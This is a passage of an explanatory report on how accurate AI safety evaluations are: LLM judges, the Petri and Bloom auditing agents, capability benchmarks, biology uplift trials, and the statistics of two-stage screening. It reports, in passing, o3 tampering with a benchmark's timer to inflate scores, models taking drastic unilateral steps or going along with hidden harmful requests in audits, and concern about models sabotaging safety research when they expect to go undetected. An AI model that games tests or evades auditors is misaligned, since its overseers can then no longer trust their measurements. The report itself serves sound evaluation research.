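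Changing the cutoff did not solve the problem. The researchers checked this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5, and one judge's value ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on one model's outputs, depending on the attack. Averaging several judges did not help either. On some kinds of request, almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer.

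By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, so about 22% of the first judge's flags were right. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but its report that the lowest harm scores were the most common supports the counts.) Part of the reason is that automated red-teaming can make a very large number of attempts. One method makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, and researchers normally count the attack as a success if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand would raise about ten false flags, on average, in 10,000 harmless outputs. When the researchers adjusted for false alarms on one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate turned out to have the lowest.

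The "close to chance" result applies only to flagged outputs. The researchers labelled no others, so they left out the plain refusals, which most judges would have got right, and could not count the harmful outputs that the first judge had passed. The judges were also specialised safety models from 2024, much less capable than the general models that developers can use as judges today. Still, the study shows that a judge's accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to its accuracy in a search that keeps whatever it flags.

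### Auditing agents: Petri

An auditing agent has a harder job than a judge because it must first create a situation in which a model might misbehave. It can fail because the situation doesn't bring out the behaviour or because the judge mislabels what happened.

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. It has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. An audit has four steps:

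1. A researcher writes a seed instruction in plain language, such as a request to test whether a model will report wrongdoing that it finds in a company's files.
2. An auditor model plans the test and simulates everything around the target model. It writes the user's messages, invents tools and makes up their results. It can also go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
3. A judge model scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
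4. People read the transcripts that the scores single out.

Petri's dimensions vary in breadth. Its documentation defines "concerning" as the target doing something concretely concerning or dangerous, while "needs attention" covers anything that deserves a look for any reason. A high "needs attention" score is therefore a reason to read the transcript but doesn't establish misconduct.

The judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10, and researchers usually rescale the scores to 0 to 1, so a 4 becomes 0.33. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each model through 181 seed instructions with each of two auditors and used three judges to score every transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model. A model's average depends partly on how many seeds give it an opportunity to misbehave, so an average of 0.15 does not mean that it misbehaves 15% of the time. Suppose a model scores 1 on half of the seeds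 that give it an opportunity to deceive a user, and 0 on everything else. It would average 0.05 if 10 of 100 seeds gave it that opportunity, and 0.20 if 40 did. Because the mix of seeds is largely arbitrary, Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

Even judgements about which model is worse depend on how the auditor behaves. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor revised each of its actions to look more like real use. Average scores for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had been drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios that combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The more realistic audits never produced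 that combination. They more often hid a harmful request inside routine work, and the Claude models were more likely to go along with it.

Auditors also find more when they are given more turns. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns spread over several branches instead of a single run of 30, the worst branch was more concerning than either the ordinary audit or the more realistic one. A low Petri score therefore partly reflects how long the auditor tried.

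### How well Petri's judge matches people

When a behaviour is rare, a flag can be weak evidence of it, as the UK AI Security Institute found. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a modified version of Petri to place four models in the role of research assistant at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. An LLM grader flagged some of the transcripts as sabotage. People reviewed a subset of the flagged transcripts and found that every transcript in that subset was a false alarm.

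The grader may still be good, because if no model sabotages anything, every flag is false however specific the grader is. But the institute had no confirmed cases of sabotage, so it could not measure how often the grader would miss one, and it found the grader hard to tune. Souly and colleagues relied on human review instead. They warn that they might not catch a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of going undetected.

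Other checks on these judges are small. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts that Petri had flagged for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A judge that scored one dimension at a time matched their labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores every dimension at once. This is useful for setting up a judge, but the sample included only flagged transcripts, so it cannot show how many cases Petri missed.

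*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) included transcripts that its judges had passed. It checked three judges that assess whether coding agents do more than they were asked, using ten audits for each. One judge agreed with the human reader on seven of its ten. The paper attributes the disagreement to the reader, who had ignored minor file edits that the rubric counted. Even if the result is taken at face value, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The paper presents the exercise as a way to catch a badly miscalibrated judge, and ten cases are too few to show much more than that.

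Some researchers compare judges with each other instead, which is much cheaper. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three judges scored the same audits, and their overall agreement ranged from 0.63 for compliance with harmful requests to 0.75 for sycophancy, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of the three ranked the transcripts very similarly, while the third differed from both. These figures don't show whether the judges are accurate, because judges can agree on a wrong score. The paper's main finding is that the auditor can elicit different behaviour depending on the context it is given.

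The most promising way to measure how often a screen misses a behaviour is to test it on models where the behaviour has been planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty, that the models do not disclose when asked. If an auditor fails to find one, researchers know it is a miss. However, behaviour trained in on purpose may be easier or harder to find than behaviour that arises by accident.

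### Auditing agents: Bloom

Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, measures how often a model shows one behaviour the researcher chooses. Petri explores broadly and may reveal unexpected behaviours, so a researcher might use it to find a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. First, a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example. It then writes scenarios meant to elicit the behaviour. Next, an agent runs the scenarios, simulating the user and any tools. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a second judge summarises the whole set. The main result, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

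Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Because the sample is small, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. These two models also had an advantage because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying their mistakes.

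A Spearman correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the transcripts. A judge that scored everything two points too high could still have a perfect correlation, but it would count every transcript that deserved a 5 or a 6 as meeting the threshold of 7. The team therefore checked agreement by score range and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels matched best at the low and high ends, which is reassuring for blatant cases. Errors in the middle can still change the elicitation rate, and scenarios with middling scores also varied most when the team repeated them.

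The team also tested Bloom for misses. They instructed models to behave in ten unusual ways, such as flattering users or becoming more and more enthusiastic, and hid those instructions from the agent running the test and from the judge. Bloom scored the altered model clearly higher than the normal one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the normal model promoted itself about as often, so Bloom probably made no mistake there. A subtle tendency would be a harder test than these strong habits, which were produced by direct instruction and which Bloom was told to look for.

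The agent that runs the scenarios mattered too. When GPT-5 ran the test for growing enthusiasm, the altered and normal models differed by about one point, compared with about six for the other agents. The judge was the same each time, so GPT-5's conversations had failed to bring out the habit. For auditing agents in general, a flagged transcript is often a false alarm, but someone can check by reading it. A miss is more serious because if the agent never provokes a behaviour, there is no transcript of it to read.

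### Capability benchmarks

Benchmarks for dangerous abilities have to use proxy tasks, such as correcting a faulty laboratory procedure. Developers compare the score with a cutoff, often the score of human experts. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the tests that eight developers had disclosed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all used multiple-choice or short-answer tests of biological knowledge, and several used the same tests or versions of them. Any fault in a popular benchmark is therefore likely to affect more than one company's screen.

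The choice of proxy can determine whether a model appears to outperform specialists. OpenAI gave GPT-5 and earlier models two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Every model beat the median expert score of 22.1% on 350 virology questions, but all of them scored below the median expert score of 42% on 108 open-ended questions about common laboratory protocols.

The virology test also shows signs of saturation, which happens when most models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. In an earlier version, described in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), even GPT-4o beat the average human score of 40%. A developer can't use a cutoff that every recent model passes to decide which one needs a closer look. SecureBio, which develops the test, later made it harder by allowing more than one correct answer to each question.

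Saturation causes false alarms in capability tests, where a high score is a warning, and missed problems in refusal tests, where a high score is reassuring. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.00 for avoiding threatening hate speech on the company's standard prompts but 0.82 on a harder set. Its score for avoiding help with non-violent crime fell from 1.00 to 0.91. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI said that the standard set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety, and planned to stop publishing it.

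Contamination also produces false alarms, because it makes a score overstate the model's ability. It happens when the model saw the answers in its training data or found them online during the test. OpenAI blocks certain websites during some tests and uses a classifier to look for cheating. It also rewrote the protocol questions from a published multiple-choice set, but acknowledges that online discussion of the original could still have helped the models.

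Keeping a test private is a better defence, although outsiders then can't check the questions. It also helps evaluators distinguish cheating from legitimate use of the web. On an unpublished set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, web browsing raised o3's score by 7%. The answers were not online, so browsing presumably helped the model work them out, as it might help a real attacker. Removing web access from every test would hide that ability.

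A model can also raise its score by tampering with the test. When METR tested o3 on making a piece of software run faster, the model interfered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer. METR scored these attempts as zero, but an automated scorer that didn't check for tampering would have recorded them as exceptional results.

### What a low benchmark score can support

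Saturation, contamination and tampering all make a model look more capable than it is, whereas weak elicitation makes it look less capable. For example, OpenAI tests its models on simulated cyberattacks against small computer networks. Without hints, GPT-5's main reasoning model solved none of the scenarios, while the smaller "mini" version solved one of them twice in 30 attempts. With hints, the smaller model also solved a scenario that no earlier model had. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the main model typically stopped working sooner. If so, its lower score was partly due to a lack of persistence, which a user might be able to change with a different prompt.

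A test can also miss a capability if it allows too few attempts. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, failed the same scenario in all 16 of its original attempts. When OpenAI later gave it 30 attempts, it succeeded once. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, the first test had a 58% chance of recording no successes. An attacker can keep trying, so even a success rate this low could matter.

Published margins of error can understate this uncertainty. OpenAI calculates them by repeatedly resampling the attempts a model made at each problem. If the model failed every time, every resample contains only failures and the calculated margin is zero. But 30 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. OpenAI warns that the margins can be too narrow, especially when there are few attempts and the score is close to 0% or 100%. The method also leaves out most of the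 uncertainty about whether another set of problems would have been easier.

Developers can see and investigate a benchmark's false alarms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, crossed an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold. When a model scores below its true ability, nobody has a reason to look again. A low score is good evidence that the model failed the benchmark's tasks with the tools and number of attempts it was given. To claim that the model lacks the ability, a developer also has to show that better tools, more attempts or a more persistent version of the model would not have changed the result.

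## What do confirmatory evaluations involve, and how far can they be trusted?

Confirmatory evaluations, whether red-teaming, testing by outside organisations or uplift trials, depend mostly on people. Biology is the main case, partly because its screening tests stopped being reassuring early. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti of METR points out that until recently developers could cite below-expert scores to help rule out risks. Once models outscored experts, someone had to find out how much the scores meant in a real laboratory.

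### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming is the quicker kind of confirmatory work. Before releasing a model, developers have internal and outside specialists probe it, then publish a summary in a system card, the report that accompanies the model. For instance, Google asked experts to judge whether two of its Gemini systems could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

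*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming exercises have two gaps. Red teams stop once the model produces harmful content, without testing whether a user could act on it. They also rarely report how the model's help compares with what a motivated person could do using a search engine. Red teaming can therefore show that a model gives dangerous answers, but not that those answers make an attack more likely to succeed.

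The verdict also depends on who judges. The human raters in *Chain of Risk* sometimes disagreed about severity. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research showing that gaps in knowledge and personal biases make human raters inconsistent. They also cite a Nuclear Threat Initiative report in which even biosecurity experts differed widely on how much risk AI adds.

One survey shows how wide such differences can be. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Respondents estimated the probability that an accidental or deliberate disease outbreak caused by people would kill at least 100,000 or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of respondents put it at 0.005% or less and another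 quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

Two people who disagree about the size of a risk could still agree that a particular answer is dangerous. But a specialist who thinks novices can do very little with written instructions will probably grade those instructions as less harmful. System cards give few details about their methods, so readers usually can't tell whether a second panel would have reached the same verdict.

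### The Active Site trial

An uplift trial is designed to answer the question that red-teaming leaves open. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. They then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

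Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. Three of these, the core tasks, used low-risk materials to represent the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and nobody taught them. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Before the work began, the team registered its main measure, the number of people who completed all three core tasks.

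Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is far too small to suggest that AI hindered anyone.

Results on the individual tasks slightly favored the AI group. Its members had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, with the largest difference being 69% against 55%, and a slightly lower rate on the fifth, at 16% against 18%. None of these differences was statistically significant across all 153 people, although the largest was significant among the 128 who attended regularly. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead on 21 of them. Because the steps come in sequence, a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, so this result is weaker evidence than a lead on 21 independent measures would be.

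Because so few people had finished, the team pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range, so AI might be a slight hindrance, make no difference or more than double the success rate. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

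The trial had some ties to the companies whose models it tested. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped pay for it and had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### What the low completion rates could not show

The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Only 6.6% of the internet group did, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power, and it corresponds to the sensitivity of a screening test.

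Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also shows how one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as Active Site had, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

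The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that should concern evaluators. If AI had raised completion fivefold, about 25 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. The fivefold cutoff is debatable, because a smaller improvement could still matter if many people made the attempt.

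Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They want researchers to set a limit in advance and test whether the effect falls below it. To make misses rarer, they propose trials with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, at the usual significance level of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter level, 0.005, for new causal claims. The stricter level reduces false findings, but a trial with the same number of participants will miss more real effects. For a test of danger, where a miss is worse than a false alarm, 0.05 seems better.

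The trial also had limits that more participants would not have fixed. Nobody had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. AI might help more with the parts that the trial left out than with the parts it tested, or it might help less.

The participants may also have used AI poorly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask why an experiment went wrong. But on the one task with enough successes to analyse, neither heavier use of AI nor uploading more images predicted success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

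Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes work by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. The researchers used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to re-examine a planning decision that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as making the decision correctly. But many had requested several options, only some of which were right, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people ended up with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded.

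The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the apparent 21% (12 of 56). This is an upper estimate because some people with a wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway. It still weakens the view that poor manual skill was the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find more uplift, because they found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

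The revised count also shows that confirmatory tests have their own labelling problems. Two teams disagreed about whether nearly half of those 56 people had made the right decision. The main result is more reliable because it depended on laboratory measurements, with criteria the team fixed before it knew who was in which group.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and can't easily learn from text. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Inexperience was a real obstacle in the trial, where about 94% of the novices failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. But it didn't stop everyone, as nine people succeeded, five of them without any AI.

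### Why a computer-based study found large gains

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models from about the same period and found that AI helped novices a great deal. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after statistical adjustment.

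Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is a large gain. The paper describes this as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure.

Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the VCT, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The comparison with experts probably favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

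The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. In the computer-based study, a participant succeeded by submitting the right answer, which a model could often supply. On two of the benchmarks, the best models working alone scored 49% and 61%, while novices using AI scored 25% and 42%, so many participants would have done better by copying the model's answer. A laboratory task has no answer to copy, because the participant has to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and ask a useful question about it. In the Active Site trial, a participant also had to succeed at three such tasks, so someone who failed one of them failed overall, even if AI had helped with the other two.

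The one benchmark on which AI made no clear difference supports this explanation. Participants averaged 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper describing the central method, and they suspect that this left little for AI to add. If so, much of AI's value on the other benchmarks came from finding and explaining information. The evidence is tentative because the researchers accidentally omitted part of the instructions for this benchmark and some models refused to help.

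The computer-based study is therefore closer to a screening test than its design suggests. It had human participants and a comparison group, like a confirmatory trial, but its questions came from the kind of benchmark developers already use for screening. Adding people shows whether a novice can get the model's knowledge out of it, but not whether that knowledge is enough for laboratory work.

The result on the first point is worrying. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having had trouble with the models' safeguards. These were the ordinary safeguards, which the Active Site trial had partly switched off.

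Neither study covers people with intermediate skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of novices could miss that effect no matter how many people took part.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 respondents to predict how many people would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts.

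| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though only 17 virologists took part, so the differences between groups are uncertain. The superforecasters' forecast for the internet group was close, but they still expected AI to double the completion rate.

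These errors matter for two-stage testing because the second stage often consists of experts judging what a novice could do with a model's output. Experts made that judgement before the trial and were wrong about novices both with and without AI. The trial provided information that they could not have got by studying the benchmark scores more closely.

The effect on their view of the overall danger was modest. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When respondents imagined a later trial in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it succeeded, the median rose to 0.7%. They evidently thought a novice would need much besides laboratory skill to cause an outbreak.

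The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a real repeat of the trial in 2026. Respondents answered before the finding that bad advice had spoiled many participants' plans, so the forecast may prove too low.

### Trials with newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. The AI developer Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage. The newer trials in this field have asked people to write plans rather than do laboratory work.

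*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large confirmatory evaluation that Amazon staff carried out with specialists from the firm Nemesys Insights before a model's release. People with little scientific training planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used a search engine, a second used the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

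The experts rated instructions in some of the plans written with the model as highly as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD. But the team confirmed a material improvement over the search engine only for radiological weapons. Without the comparison group, a red team that had seen only the AI-assisted plans might have reported uplift in other fields as well. This is why Gupta and colleagues insist on separating preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings.

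The results for revised plans need more caution. Everyone who revised a plan did so with the model, and nobody had a second day without it, so some of any improvement could have come from the extra day.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller planning trial. It tested whether Beam, the company's new model, helped a novice more than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The sample was small and included a significant outlier, and Reflection concluded from this that neither model offers material uplift. Such a sample supports almost no conclusion, least of all a reassuring one. Comparing two models also shows only which one helps more, not how much either adds to what a novice can do with a search engine.

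One advantage of comparing models is speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot outside biology. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A developer could fit a trial like this between training a model and releasing it because a computer can score the task immediately, which is seldom true of laboratory biology.

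### Time, cost and the case for regular trials

The Active Site trial ran for eight weeks, but preparing and completing it took four people more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit the participants. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way.

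Money was less of an obstacle. Righetti, who helped run the trial and is one of its senior authors, puts its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. He estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million to create and gives a figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model for very little money. But if a benchmark helps to rule out danger only while models score below experts, it loses much of that value once models overtake the experts, which often happens within months. Righetti thinks the scarcest resource is people who can organise such a trial well.

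He proposes that developers keep screening each release with benchmarks, while a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, checks what the benchmark scores mean for real users. Each trial could include several models, which saves money but can make the results harder to interpret. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch freely between models, so the trial measured the help available from all of them together and can't show what each one contributed.

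Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to use such trials to interpret benchmarks. They define uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and would estimate it for a new model with a formula of this form:

predicted uplift = (weight 1 × benchmark score 1) + (weight 2 × benchmark score 2) + …

Researchers would fit the weights using older models that had been through both benchmarks and trials. They would then run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a set level. But two trials a year would produce ten results in five years, too few to fit reliable weights for more than one or two benchmarks. The newest models would also usually score higher than any model used to fit the formula.

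Righetti's proposal requires that developers be able to reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a bad trial result, and a few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't take them back, so trial results that arrive six months later are too late.

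He also warns that a trial can underestimate what a model makes possible. Its result depends on both the model's ability and the participants' skill in using it, and many people are slow to learn. Other companies may spend months building tools that make the same model more useful. This is the elicitation problem again, with a human user in place of a prompt, so even a large trial that finds no uplift applies only to those users, with those tools, at that time. Trials may also overestimate the danger, for example by giving novices a fully equipped laboratory, and Righetti says nobody yet knows which error is larger.

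He therefore advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. The classifiers that now block dangerous biology content probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a positive result before starting would have no safeguards ready when the result came.

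## How do the errors of two tests combine, and how can they be measured?

The error rates of a two-stage procedure can differ greatly from those of either test alone. If the tests err independently, calculating these rates takes only multiplication. It is much harder to find out whether their errors are independent and how many harmful cases the screen missed.

### Two tests in series

In series testing, the second test examines only the cases the screen flagged, and a case is confirmed only if the second test flags it too. In the earlier example, the screen flagged 585 of 10,000 transcripts, 90 of them harmful and 495 harmless. Suppose these go to a second test with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Suppose also that the tests err independently, so the second test is no more likely to flag a harmless transcript that the screen flagged than one it didn't.

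On average, the second test confirms 85.5 of the 90 harmful transcripts and 9.9 of the 495 harmless ones. About 90% of confirmed flags are therefore right, compared with 15% of the screen's flags. The general rules are:

sensitivity of the sequence = sensitivity of test 1 × sensitivity of test 2

specificity of the sequence = specificity of test 1 + (1 − specificity of test 1) × specificity of test 2

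The specificity rule has two parts because the screen can pass a harmless transcript, or the screen can flag it and the second test can clear it. Here the two tests in sequence have a sensitivity of 85.5% and a specificity of 99.9%. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for neglected tropical diseases, uses the same rules to argue that test developers don't need to create a single perfect test.

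But combining the tests this way also reduces sensitivity. The screen misses 10 of the 100 harmful transcripts and the second test misses another 4.5, for a total of 14.5. A perfect second test would recover the 4.5 but none of the 10, because those transcripts never reach it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about medicine, that a poor first test limits the whole sequence however good the second one is.

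If the errors of OpenAI's two biology monitors are independent, their sensitivities multiply. One monitor has a sensitivity of 96.0% and the other has a sensitivity of 83.8% on difficult cases, so the pair would have a sensitivity of about 80%.

A developer could instead run both tests on every transcript and act if either one flags it. In the example, this catches 99.5 of the 100 harmful transcripts but raises 683 false alarms, so only about 13% of the flagged transcripts are harmful. The developer must also run the second test 10,000 times instead of 585, which is rarely possible if that test is review by a human expert. Which arrangement is better depends partly on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

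### When the tests make the same mistakes

The 90% figure relies heavily on the tests' errors being independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another. The errors of two AI judges might not be independent, since both might react to an alarming topic and so raise the same false alarms.

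The next table repeats the example, varying only the share of the screen's 495 false alarms that the second test wrongly confirms.

| Share of false alarms wrongly confirmed | False alarms left | Share of confirmed flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 9.9 | 90% |
| 5% | 25 | 78% |
| 10% | 50 | 63% |
| 20% | 99 | 46% |
| 40% | 198 | 30% |

The last row is the worst case for a second test with 98% specificity. The test wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless transcripts, or 198, and in the last row the screen also flagged all of them. A developer that checked the second test on a random set of harmless transcripts would measure 98% specificity in every row. To find out which row applies, it has to check the second test on the screen's false alarms.

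Even moderate dependence has a large effect. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the general rule for harmless cases:

false positive rate of the sequence = (1 − specificity of test 1) × (1 − specificity of test 2) + covariance

The covariance measures how much more often the two tests raise a false alarm on the same transcript than they would by chance. In this example, the product of their false alarm rates is only 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, so a small covariance can easily exceed it. If the correlation between the tests' results on harmless transcripts is 0.25, half of the confirmed flags are wrong.

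Correlations well above that occur in medicine. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed data on a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 people with symptoms took twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the results had been independent, about 11 would have tested positive both times, but 63 did, which gives a correlation of 0.48. Repeating the same test is an extreme case, and the errors of two different tests should usually be less correlated.

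The repeat also missed the one cancer that the first test had missed, so the two tests together caught nine of the ten cancers, or 90%, the same as the first test alone. If the tests' errors were independent, we would expect at least one test to catch 99% of cancers. With only ten cancers, the true combined figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, but the data do not support the prediction of 99%.

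Dependence has much less effect on how many harmful cases the example's sequence confirms, which is between 85 and 90 of the 100 whatever the correlation. Positive dependence even helps, because the harmful transcripts that the screen flags may be the blatant ones, which are also easy for the second test to catch. However, *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that positive dependence also makes the second test less sensitive among the cases that the first one missed. If the second test has an overall sensitivity of 95% and confirms all 90 of the flagged harmful transcripts, it can catch only five of the ten that the screen missed, so a developer that used it to look for the screen's misses would find at most half of them.

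### Why reviewing only the flags hides the misses

Suppose reviewers read only the 585 flagged transcripts and find 90 harmful ones. The screen flagged all 90, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Its specificity appears to be zero, because every harmless transcript they read was a false alarm. Only the positive predictive value, 15%, is correct. This is verification bias, the error in a test's estimated accuracy that arises when evaluators check mainly flagged cases against the truth.

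The bias remains, in a less obvious form, when reviewers check a few of the passed cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

- The scan is abnormal for 100 people. Doctors take a biopsy from 75 of them and find cancer in 50.
- The scan is normal for 400 people. Doctors take a biopsy from only 40 of them and find cancer in 5.

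Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the doctors biopsied three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling each group up to full size gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

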